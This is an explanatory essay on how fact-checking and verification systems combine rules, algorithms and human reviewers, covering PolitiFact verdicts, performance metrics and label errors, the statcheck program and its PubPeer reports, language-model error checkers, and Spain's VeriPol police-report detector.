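# Rules, algorithms and human reviewers in systems that judge whether content is true

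## The parts of a verification system and how its performance is measured

Verification systems judge whether statements are true. News organisations use them to check politicians, social media companies to decide which posts should carry a warning, researchers to find faulty statistics in published papers, and AI developers to grade language models' answers. Most combine written rules, automated methods and human reviewers. A verification pipeline is the series of steps from choosing a statement to acting on a judgement about it. A reviewer is anyone who labels, rates, approves or overrules during those steps, and the verdict is the final judgement (true, false, unsupported).

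### One claim, from debate to appeal

In the first US presidential debate of 2020, on 29 September, Donald Trump said of manufacturing that "I brought back 700,000 jobs" and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back nothing. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated the claim False. It found that manufacturing had gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, use the case to show that a checker has to find the job figures for both administrations, judge how reliable the sources are and compare the figures, which can take a professional several hours or days.

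Before a claim can be checked, it has to be selected. A rule could select every sentence that contains a number, an algorithm can rank sentences by how much the public would want to know whether they are true, or an editor can choose. In practice, fact-checkers combine these methods. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checking professionals from five continents, six of whom used software that monitors social media or live debates for claims worth checking. One interviewee, a Nigerian journalist, reviews the claims that his colleagues propose at a weekly meeting. He had also watched the output of a debate-monitoring tool from the British charity Full Fact and had concluded that it picks out superlatives and figures.

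Fact-checkers differ considerably in which statements they choose to check. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's checks of Trump's statements as president with the database of *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The *Post* had tried to catalogue all his false and misleading claims and had collected more than 30,000, but its list lacked 116 (22.6%) of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Of a random sample of 100 statements checked by PolitiFact, Snopes had also checked 8 and FactCheck.org 21.

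The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted evidence from primary sources such as court documents or official statistics, while automated systems mostly retrieve secondary sources (Wikipedia, news articles and earlier fact-checks). A claim must also be stated precisely before it can be checked against evidence. For the jobs claim, this means deciding whether "brought back" refers to the net gain since inauguration, and up to which month. *SoK*, a review of formal methods in fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), lists nine stages in the professional routine: monitor, select, match against earlier checks, construct a checkable claim, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. It finds that automated pipelines largely leave out constructing the claim and correcting a published verdict. Failing to construct the claim precisely would be a serious omission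 for the jobs claim, since the figure of 916,000 depends on where the counting starts, and PolitiFact had to defend its starting point as the fairest comparison.

The verdict can come from a threshold (for example, false if the number is off by more than a tenth), a program trained on past verdicts, or an editorial meeting. Organisations also report verdicts on different scales. PolitiFact has six grades from True to Pants on Fire, the *Post* gives one to four Pinocchios, and others write a sentence or two. Kekatos and colleagues found no agreed way to convert between them. Where PolitiFact and the *Post* had both graded a Trump statement, Markowitz and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 between the grades, but hardly any disagreement over whether the statement was false. The *Post*'s database held only statements that its staff had already judged false or misleading, which makes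 the agreement on falsity less impressive. There were no contradictory verdicts in the comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org, which partly avoids this problem but rests on 21 overlapping statements.

A newspaper acts on a verdict by publishing it. A platform may label a post or take it down, often under a rule that links each verdict to a consequence so that software can carry it out. The person who posted it may then object. In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act governs such complaints. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must reverse an unjustified decision without undue delay, give reasons for its answer, and reach that answer under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". According to a close reading on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog (2024), this may not guarantee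 human review of every complaint, because the wording leaves room for staff to supervise the process without examining each case.

### What the people in a pipeline do

People have very different amounts of power in a verification system depending on where they take part, so it is not very informative to say only that a system includes them. Some write the rules, such as the definition that separates "half true" from "mostly false". Others label the examples an algorithm learns from, and the algorithm picks up their habits. Guo and colleagues cite research in which journalists trusted stories from male sources more and saw less need to verify them. A program that learns what to check from journalists' past choices could acquire the same preference.

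In many newsrooms, people approve every verdict. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that his whole team must agree before an article appears, to guard against bias. Approving every verdict is hard with millions of posts, so a larger system may let the algorithm decide and allow a reviewer to replace its verdict with their own. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to remain aware of automation bias.

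Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition that covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct software cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. The effects may differ in size in fact-checking, but an editor who approves machine verdicts all day faces much the same temptation, and the editor's approval may add little. A reviewer who overrules the machine freely runs the opposite risk of rejecting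 correct verdicts, which experimenters have studied with a lie-detection algorithm.

Auditors check a sample of verdicts to find out how often the system errs. Markowitz and colleagues did this on a very small scale when all four of them rechecked ten randomly chosen statements without consulting any published fact-check. They agreed unanimously on eight and split three to one on the other two, where the dissenter thought the statement was false but the evidence was too ambiguous for a firm label. Random selection is important because a sample of cases that a program flags will miss the errors the program doesn't detect. People who hear appeals likewise see only the cases in which somebody objected.

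### What a verdict of "true" is about

In the plainest sense, a claim is true if it matches the facts. The claim that manufacturing employment rose by 700,000, for example, is true if employment rose by that amount. But checkers cannot compare a claim directly with the world. Kekatos and colleagues cite Lucas Graves's ethnography of American fact-checkers, who he observed reconciling claims with a web of sources they already accept.

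Many automated systems judge only whether a given source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states that its method assumes the evidence documents are factual. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the system often does not assess the evidence itself. Given a campaign leaflet containing the figure 700,000, such a system would label a claim repeating that figure "supported", which would be correct by the system's definition even if the figure were false.

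A false statement can still be sincere. Trump may have believed his figure, and Markowitz and colleagues point out that most definitions of lying require an intent to deceive. People are bad at judging sincerity. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, by Bond and DePaulo, in which people without special training classified 54% of messages correctly, when guessing would get 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. The gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are telling the truth. With equal numbers of truths and lies, these rates mean that people call 57% of messages true, which matches the average Bond and DePaulo found. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a stronger truth bias leads people to suspect fewer honest speakers and believe more liars, without improving overall accuracy.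 Fact-checkers avoid much of this problem by comparing what someone said with outside evidence instead of studying how they said it.

Other systems treat raters' approval as a proxy for truth, which works only to the extent that the raters know the facts and reward them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) shows how a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure. In a hand inspection of suspicious items from language model tests, the most common fault was a label that marked a response as correct because it satisfied the rule used to build the test, sometimes when the rejected response served the request better. Mistakes in older preference labels, which record which of two answers a rater preferred, also reappeared in newer tests whose builders had assumed the labels were correct.

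### Rules and standards

Every step of the pipeline needs instructions, which can be rules or standards in the sense used in legal theory. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when a legal command gets its content. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what somebody did. In verification, "flag any figure that differs from the official one by more than 10%" is a rule, and two people or programs that apply it will reach the same result. "Flag statements with missing context" is a standard, as is PolitiFact's criterion for selecting statements, which is whether a typical person would hear the statement and wonder if it was true.

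Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create because their requirements have to be worked out in advance. Standards leave that work to everyone who later has to interpret them, both the people deciding how to act and the adjudicator. A rule is therefore likely to be the better choice where the same question comes up thousands of times, and a standard where the cases are few and unlike one another. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires of them.

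A rule misfires on cases its writers did not foresee. The 10% rule correctly catches a claim of 700,000 when the official figure is 450,000. But it also catches a speaker who accurately quoted the official figure a week before the statistics office revised it, and it misses a speaker who picks a convenient starting year and then quotes the official number for it exactly. Exceptions can fix some of these errors. Under Kaplow's distinction, a rule with many exceptions is still a rule, because how detailed a law is is a separate question from whether its content is set before or after the act.

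Publishing a rule lets people contest its results. A politician whose claim is rated False can redo the arithmetic and point out any mistake. The code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which Kekatos and colleagues describe as the profession's standard, requires sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that her organisation avoids paid recognition tools so that readers can use the same ones. But speakers can also adapt their claims to a published rule. If the Nigerian journalist was right about the debate tool, it might miss a candidate's claim that "we brought the factories home", which contains no figure or superlative. A vague standard is harder to evade, but it also makes a checker's mistakes harder to prove.

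### Measuring performance

Suppose a system checks 100 statements, 20 of which are false, and flags the ones it classifies as false.

| | Actually false | Actually true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a system checks 100 statements, 20 of which are false. The base rate, the share of checked statements that are false, is 20%. Sensitivity is the share of false statements that the system flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of true statements that it wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false: 16 of 24, or 67%. It drops when the base rate drops, even if sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88%, but a system that never flagged anything would still score 80%.

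The share of statements flagged (24%) also differs from the share that are false (20%), and the difference can be far larger. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared the error rates that automated checkers reported for language models with the rates based on labels. For one model's output on a set of news articles, the error rate was 4.8% according to the labels and 26.3% according to one of the checkers.

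All of this assumes that someone knows which 20 statements are false. In practice the columns come from reference labels, the answers that the builders of a test treat as correct, and these often come from reviewers. One check on the labels is inter-rater agreement, which is how often reviewers who judge the same item independently reach the same verdict. The raw percentage can overstate how reliable the reviewers are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two reviewers each call 20 of the 100 statements false and 14 of those are the same, they also both call 74 statements true, for a raw agreement of 88%. Two reviewers who each assigned 20 False labels at random would already agree about 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625.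 When two coders in the study by Markowitz and colleagues matched statements between the PolitiFact and *Post* lists, they agreed on 92.8%, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related correction, was 0.797.

Reviewers can agree on a label that is wrong. If 7 of the 100 reference labels are mistaken, a flawless system scores 93%, while a system that repeats the labellers' mistakes scores 100%. With two possible verdicts, the real accuracy can differ from the measured figure by up to the share of wrong labels, so a measured 88% is compatible with anything from 81% to 95%. A lead of two or three points proves little on such a test. Label errors also occur outside fact-checking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found them in all ten datasets it examined. On the mislabelled images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the ranking of models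 changed significantly when the labels were corrected.

It is realistic for about 7% of the labels in a test to be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,749 items from 14 tests in which a system must decide whether a document supports a statement. Four language models judged every item. Two of the researchers then examined the 344 items (19.7%) where at least one model contradicted the label and three automated judges found nothing wrong with its reasoning. They found that 117 were mislabelled (6.7% of all items) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68, the models were wrong. After the team corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, OpenAI's model o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on macro F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity for each verdict and averages the results. MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, fell from second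 place to fifth among nine systems.

The method finds a wrong label only if some language model disputed it. Errors that people and models share stay in the data, so 6.7% is a minimum. The corrections also lean towards the answers language models tend to give, which probably favours the models somewhat in the new ranking, although Seo and colleagues left out the four that did the flagging. The ambiguous items are a harder problem because they cannot be corrected. If a document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000, the right label depends on the rounding convention, which may have differed between tests. The two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the items in their first round.

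## Statcheck: a fixed rule for checking statistics in scientific papers

Statcheck is a free program that checks whether the numbers in a reported statistical test are consistent with each other. It is used mainly in psychology, where many conclusions rest on significance tests. In these tests, a researcher summarizes the data in a test statistic, such as t or F, and uses it to calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below .05. Anyone can recompute the p-value without the original data by using the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that depends largely on the sample size.

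Michèle Nuijten, a methodologist at Tilburg University, recalled how statcheck began in *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, a 2024 podcast interview from the Association for Psychological Science. Two colleagues had noticed mismatched numbers in a prominent paper and then checked p-values by hand, over a thousand of them, she thought. The work was slow and error-prone, so she and Sacha Epskamp automated it.

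### How the rule works

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how statcheck checks an article in four steps. The program first converts the article to plain text. It then searches the text for five kinds of test (t, F, r, χ² and Z) reported in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), for example "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001", where 37 is the degrees of freedom. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, assuming a two-tailed test, in which a difference in either direction would have counted as evidence. Finally, it compares the result with the reported p-value.

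Any mismatch between the reported and recomputed p-values is an inconsistency. If the mismatch moves the result across the .05 line, it is a gross inconsistency, also called a decision inconsistency in later work. For example, a reported .040 that should be .060 is a gross inconsistency, but a reported .020 that should be .030 is only an inconsistency because both values are below .05.

Authors usually round their test statistics, and the program allows for this. For example, a paper might report "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which contradicts the reported p < .05. But the unrounded t could be anywhere between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Since the lowest is under .05, the program accepts the result.

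Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = .034". The two-tailed p-value is about .068, and rounding can't explain the difference, because any t between 1.895 and 1.905 gives a p-value of about .067 to .069. The program therefore flags a gross inconsistency. A reader who knows that the researchers ran a one-tailed test sees no error. Such a test counts only a difference in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value to .034 if the effect goes that way. The line could also come from a two-tailed test with a t of 2.23 that somebody mistyped. Nuijten compares a flag to the sum 2 + 4 = 5, where any of the three numbers could be wrong.

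To allow for one-tailed tests, statcheck searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one of these words and halving the p-value would make the result consistent, it drops the flag. It therefore wrongly flags one-tailed tests that are described in other words, such as "we tested whether the trained group scored higher". It also misses errors, because a single "directional" about some other test removes the flag from every wrongly halved p-value in the article. Böschen explains in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) that if the effect goes against the prediction, the correct one-tailed p-value is 1 − p/2. For a two-tailed p-value of .068, that is .966, which statcheck would flag because the only one-tailed value it tries is p/2.

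| Test behind t(28) = 1.90 | Reported p | One of the three words in the article? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tailed, effect as predicted | .034 | Yes | No flag, correctly |
| One-tailed, effect as predicted | .034 | No | False alarm |
| One-tailed, effect against prediction | .966 | Yes or no | False alarm |
| Two-tailed, p halved by mistake | .034 | No | Flag, correctly |
| Two-tailed, p halved by mistake | .034 | Yes, about another test | Missed error |

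The rule also contains less visible choices. For instance, it counts a result reported as "p = .05" as significant, because the papers' authors had treated it that way in 94.3% of the 236 cases that Nuijten and colleagues inspected. This choice required someone's judgement only once.

### Errors in published psychology

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program could extract test results from 16,695 of them, with 258,105 p-values in total. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one grossly inconsistent p-value.

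These shares depend heavily on how many tests an article reports. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%) but one of the lowest error rates per p-value (9.0%), because its articles reported about 23 tests on average. The survey found no general increase in errors over the period.

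Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Researchers may round p-values down to get below .05, or they may not double-check results they hoped for. Mistakes may also occur equally in both directions, with journals more likely to publish the ones that produce a significant result. The effect on the literature as a whole was modest, with 76.6% of the reported p-values significant, compared with 74.4% of the recomputed ones.

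The finding that half of all papers contain an error sounds worse than it is. The psychologist Daniël Lakens reanalysed the data and found that most deviations were small. Schmidt (2016) reports in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that Lakens attributed most of them to copying mistakes, very small p-values given as .000, "<" in place of "=", and tests that the program had misread. But the size of a deviation is a poor guide to how serious it is. Nuijten said in the interview that a t of 10.5 mistyped as 1.5 produces a large mismatch that may mean nothing, while a p-value of .06 reported as below .05 makes her "a little bit suspicious".

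### How often the flags are right

The survey team first compared statcheck with an earlier study in which people had checked 49 articles by hand. The program could read 775 (67.5%) of the 1,148 results extracted by hand. Most of the others were in tables or had another figure, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value. Statcheck marked 56 of the 775 as inconsistent (7.2%), while the hand-checkers had marked 4.3% of theirs. Eleven of the 56 flags were for "p = .000", which the hand-checkers had accepted but statcheck rejects because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. Another eleven were for p-values that had been properly corrected for running several tests. Without those 22 flags, the program's rate would have been 4.4%.

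*The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), a second validation by the developers, reported a sensitivity of 85.3% to 100%, depending on settings and assumptions. Specificity, the share of correct results that the program leaves alone, was 96.0% to 100%. Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern, used data from the same study and calculated a sensitivity of only 52%. By his count, the program rightly flagged 29 of the 1,120 tests, wrongly flagged 19 and did not recognise 435. He estimated that it had missed 27 real errors.

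The two sensitivity figures seem to differ mainly because the developers' figure excludes tests the program couldn't read, while Schmidt's includes them. If the program missed 5 errors among the tests it could read, it caught 29 of 34, which matches the developers' 85.3%. The other 22 of Schmidt's 27 missed errors are what one would expect if about 5% of the 435 unread tests were wrong. The developers' figure is more useful for knowing whether the program judged a particular result correctly, and Schmidt's is more useful for deciding whether a paper without flags is free of errors.

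His count also gives a precision of 60.4%, since 29 of the 48 flagged tests were wrong. Precision can be this low despite the low false-positive rate because only about 5% of all the tests were wrong.

Böschen's criticism concerns the tests that statcheck cannot read. He ran it on 187 short strings of made-up results and found that a semicolon instead of a comma, or square brackets around the degrees of freedom, made it skip a result. It also skipped a line with a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, both of which are impossible. In another trial he labelled made-up results with each letter of the alphabet in upper and lower case, and the program treated 43 of the 52 as chi-square tests. His conclusion that nobody should use statcheck to check results seems too strong, because his strings show which formats the program misses but not how common they are. The hand-checked articles are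 better evidence of that, and the program read two-thirds of the results in them. But his point that the output omits whatever the program could not read is important, because an author may take a short list of consistent results to mean that the paper has no errors.

### The reports on PubPeer

In August 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral researcher at Tilburg and a co-author of the survey, used statcheck to scan more than 50,000 papers. He posted the results on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research, and Motherboard dates the posting to 23 August. According to Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer*, he had originally meant to use the data as a baseline for other projects. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that posting the results would benefit psychology immediately.

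Schmidt found reports on two of his own papers and checked the flags. The first report listed 86 tests and flagged 18, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. The second flagged 17, of which 1 was a real mistake and 16 were false alarms. Only 5 of the 35 flags were right, far below the 60% in the validation data.

Most of the false alarms in the first report had the same cause. Schmidt's experiment measured the same people under several conditions, and the usual F test can give p-values that are too small if such data violate an assumption called sphericity. The Huynh–Feldt correction multiplies the degrees of freedom by a number between zero and one, which raises the p-value. Authors customarily print the corrected p-value beside the original degrees of freedom, so statcheck recomputes a p-value that is too low. The paper gave one result as "F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053". Statcheck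 recomputed the p-value as .038 and listed the result among the errors that could change significance, although the correction had made the paper's claim more cautious. Statcheck would not have flagged the result if the paper had wrongly left out the correction.

Schmidt also objected that the reports were anonymous, that nobody had read the papers first, that authors were not reliably notified, and that mistakes in the reports stayed uncorrected. PubPeer was known for exposing forged data, so authors were unsure whether they had received a friendly reminder or an accusation of misconduct. In October 2016 the German Psychological Society demanded that all incorrect entries be deleted. Schmidt wrote in May 2017 that this had not happened.

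Nuijten apologised to him for the false alarms and confirmed that the program could not handle corrected p-values. The survey had acknowledged this limit but treated it as minor, because only 0.3% of its articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction for multiple testing, and 0.03% the name "Huynh–Feldt". Schmidt doubted those counts. "Bonferroni" appeared in 7.6% of roughly 800 papers on his own computer, and 2 of the 49 hand-checked articles had used the Huynh–Feldt correction, which would have had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening if the survey's figure were right. In their 2017 validation, the developers conceded that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but concluded that corrections did not explain the high error rate in the literature.

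Both sides could be right, because a report on a named paper needs to be more accurate than a survey. A few per cent of false alarms only slightly shifts an average across a quarter of a million p-values. But false alarms can make up most of the flags in a public report on one paper, most often when the researchers applied a correction that others neglect.

Hartgerink (2016) replied to the German society that the reports were part of scientific debate and that authors could respond on the site, though only after a report had appeared. He pointed to a team that had found two mistakes in its paper because of a report, which one member called a "great service". The reports also included a note that the results needed to be checked by hand. But that job fell to the papers' authors, who had to defend their work in public against program output that nobody had checked. Someone who read Schmidt's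 method section before posting could have removed most of the false alarms in a few minutes. Doing this for every flagged paper in a set of 50,000 would have been a huge amount of work, which is presumably why nobody did it.

Because statcheck's rule is public, Schmidt could find the step where the program went wrong, predict which other papers it would misjudge and publish his argument, and Nuijten could confirm that argument by e-mail.

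### Checking before publication

False alarms do much less harm if authors see them in private and can explain them. The psychology publisher PsychOpen (2017) began running statcheck on accepted research articles at the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. Schmidt himself thought the program useful for catching typing errors in a manuscript its authors had already checked carefully.

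There is some evidence that using statcheck in peer review reduces reporting errors. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two journals that had adopted it, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Both inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

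The comparison journals help rule out a general improvement across psychology. But journals chose whether to adopt the program, and editors who adopt it may also be tightening other requirements. With only two adopters, it is hard to separate the effect of statcheck from other changes at those journals. The study also used statcheck itself to measure errors. If some authors responded to a flag by moving a result into a table or changing its format, the measured error rate would fall even though no number had been corrected. The support seems preliminary, which is also the word used in the abstract.

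### Language models as error-checkers

Statcheck looks for only one kind of mistake. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, planted errors in manuscripts to test whether the models caught them. One altered sentence claimed that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". Anyone who knows the .05 convention can see the contradiction, but statcheck would skip the sentence because it gives no test statistic. Other planted errors reversed a conclusion or put a figure in the abstract that contradicted the results.

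In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to build a checker for a wide range of mistakes in papers. In a first pass, the model lists objective errors, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. In a second, it removes false alarms from the list and marks errors that could be substantive. The team ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, with an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics. In one paper, it flagged a dataset size of 30 million pairs, when the correct figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the model must have got the correct figure from its training.

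Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%. The experts had written the study and were grading their own system. They drew 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had marked at least one error as potentially substantive, divided the papers among themselves at random and judged every flag, knowing it came from the checker. The sample excluded the nearly three-quarters of papers without a potentially substantive flag, where precision could be different. This precision is higher than statcheck's 60%, but the two figures come from different kinds of error and different graders, so they cannot be used to tell which checker is more reliable.

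To measure sensitivity, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers its members had co-written. The checker found 60% of them, averaged over three runs. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). Its sensitivity to unintentional mistakes may differ, because people who plant errors know what a checker is supposed to look for.

Unlike statcheck, the GPT-5 checker follows instructions that are mostly standards. Statcheck identifies a gross inconsistency using arithmetic and the .05 threshold, whereas the team's definition of a substantive error includes any that could cause "non-obvious confusion for a typical reader". Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human experts marked 86, but only 62 mistakes were on both lists. The checker gives a written reason for each flag, which a reader can dispute. But it has no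 fixed procedure to rerun, so a reader who finds a fault in one reason learns little about which other flags are wrong.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested a similar system on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors, each of which had led to a retraction or published correction. A language model graded whether each report contained the known error, and one of the tool's authors checked every grade. The paper argues that a single call to a language model before submission would have caught more than half of the errors. Because the test used only papers with known errors, it measured sensitivity but not how often the tool would raise false alarms about sound papers.

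False alarms would be a serious problem if anyone posted such flags in bulk, as Hartgerink did with statcheck's flags. If the 83.2% precision held for all 2,500 papers in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the average paper would receive about 0.8 false alarms. Because almost every paper has at least one flag, having one would not help an editor decide which papers to examine.

Böschen recommends more flexible software for extracting results, including language models, although he says it cannot replace a knowledgeable reader. A language model could, for example, find test results in any format and pass them to a fixed rule that recomputes them. Readers could still check the arithmetic, and authors could spot a misread number by comparing it with their paper. But the false alarms about Schmidt's papers would remain unless the model also worked out from the method section which correction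 the authors had used.

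## VeriPol: a word-based detector of false police reports in Spain

VeriPol was a computer program that estimated from the wording of a robbery report how likely the report was to be false. The Spanish National Police introduced it in 2018 and stopped using it in October 2024. Miguel Camacho-Collados, a mathematician and former police inspector, developed it with three university researchers. In Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police*, he says that some people invent a robbery to claim insurance money, and others to avoid telling their family that they lost something valuable. VeriPol's developers derived its rule statistically from old reports labelled "true" or "false", whereas people wrote statcheck's rule themselves. Mistakes in the labels could therefore become part of VeriPol's rule.

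### How the program scored a report

*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes building VeriPol from 1,122 robbery reports filed in 2015, of which 534 were true and 588 false. An officer with long experience of interrogation spent two years classifying reports, and many uncertain ones were left out.

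The software first reduced each word to its dictionary form and removed function words and the names of provinces. The developers did not want a place name to affect the score, because some police forces detected far more false reports than others, a difference that experts attributed to the skill and priorities of the local police. The software then discarded words that appeared in 1% of the reports or fewer, because a rare word can match the labels by accident, and words that appeared in almost every report with little variation. LASSO regression selected useful variables from those that remained, and ridge regression gave each selected variable a weight.

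The program added a constant to the weights that applied to a report, then converted the total, *s*, into a probability that the report was false with the logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). The word "day" had a weight of 0.48, which multiplied the odds of falsehood by about 1.62, so it raised a score of 50% to 62%. "Bus" had a weight of −0.52 and lowered a score of 50% to 37%. "Lawyer", "insurance", "helmet" and "iPhone" also raised the score, while "neighbour", "doctor", "beard" and "to shout" lowered it.

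The developers explain the pattern by what people are able to describe. Victims of real robberies give details of the attacker, the struggle and whoever helped them afterwards. Invented reports focus more on the stolen property and on why the complainant saw nothing, for example because the robber wore a helmet and came from behind. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find after seeing the weights. The paper's discussion lists "Grand", from the phone name Samsung Galaxy Grand, among the expensive brands that suggest a false report, but its table of weights lists "Grand" as a sign of a true one.

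### Officers wrote the reports

A police officer listened to the complainant and wrote the report that VeriPol scored. "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says", an officer says in AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. Part of the VeriPol training taught officers to write in a way that the software could process.

"Barely" raised the score because it tended to appear in phrases like "could barely see". But the officer might have chosen that word when the complainant said "I only saw him for a second". Many of the negations that raised the score, such as "did not attend a medical facility", read like answers to an officer's questions. Shorter reports also scored as more likely to be false. An officer who doubted a story might ask fewer questions and write less, and the program's percentage would then reflect the officer's suspicion.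 The developers had only the text of each statement, so they could not correct for the habits of individual officers.

In *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Valencia, assessed VeriPol and two other tools for a human rights organisation. They made the same objection, writing that VeriPol analyses "the story that the police officer writes himself" (quoted in *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*, by the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio).

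### How well it matched the labels

To test the program, the developers left out one report at a time, fitted the model to the other 1,121 and scored the missing one. The program classified 91.5% correctly. It caught 545 of the 588 false reports, a sensitivity of 92.7%, and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

Two expert officers judged 659 of the same reports from the text alone. They got 76% and 73% right, while VeriPol got 93%. One officer called 37% of the true reports false, and the other called 61% false. Most people have a truth bias, but these officers erred heavily towards suspicion, which is a good reason to give them some help.

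VeriPol's accuracy in ordinary use is probably lower than 91.5%. The test left out the uncertain reports, which would be the hardest for any method to classify. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the developers selected the words again each time they held out a report for testing. The settings it gives for two of the rival methods imply a single fixed set of 160 variables, so the developers may have used the held-out report to help select the words used to judge it.

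It also matters how the labelling officer knew which reports were false. Scientific American says that all the cases were closed, because a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues mention only the officer's review. If the labels came from his reading, VeriPol was trained to reproduce one officer's judgments, which gave it an unfair advantage over two officers who had never seen them. If the labels came from case outcomes, they are better evidence, but the "false" examples include only reports by people who confessed. Liars who avoided suspicion would be missing or among the unsolved cases.

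### Confession as a reference label

VeriPol gave the officer a probability that the report was false, and the officer decided what to do next. The police told the Valencia researchers that using the program was voluntary and that no score required an officer to investigate. An officer who suspected a false report, because of the score or for any other reason, could question the complainant again. Trainers told officers to be polite in these interviews and to remember that the complainant might be innocent. According to AlgorithmWatch's source at the Interior Ministry, a complaint counted as false only once the complainant admitted it was untrue.

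The developers tried this procedure in June 2017 at four police departments in Murcia and six in Málaga, for five days in each city. Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados report in *Applications of Data Science in Policing* that two specialists went to each city to train the local officers and supervise the work. The police ran VeriPol on all new robbery reports and all robbery cases still open from 2017. Of the people they questioned after a high score, 83.54% confessed.

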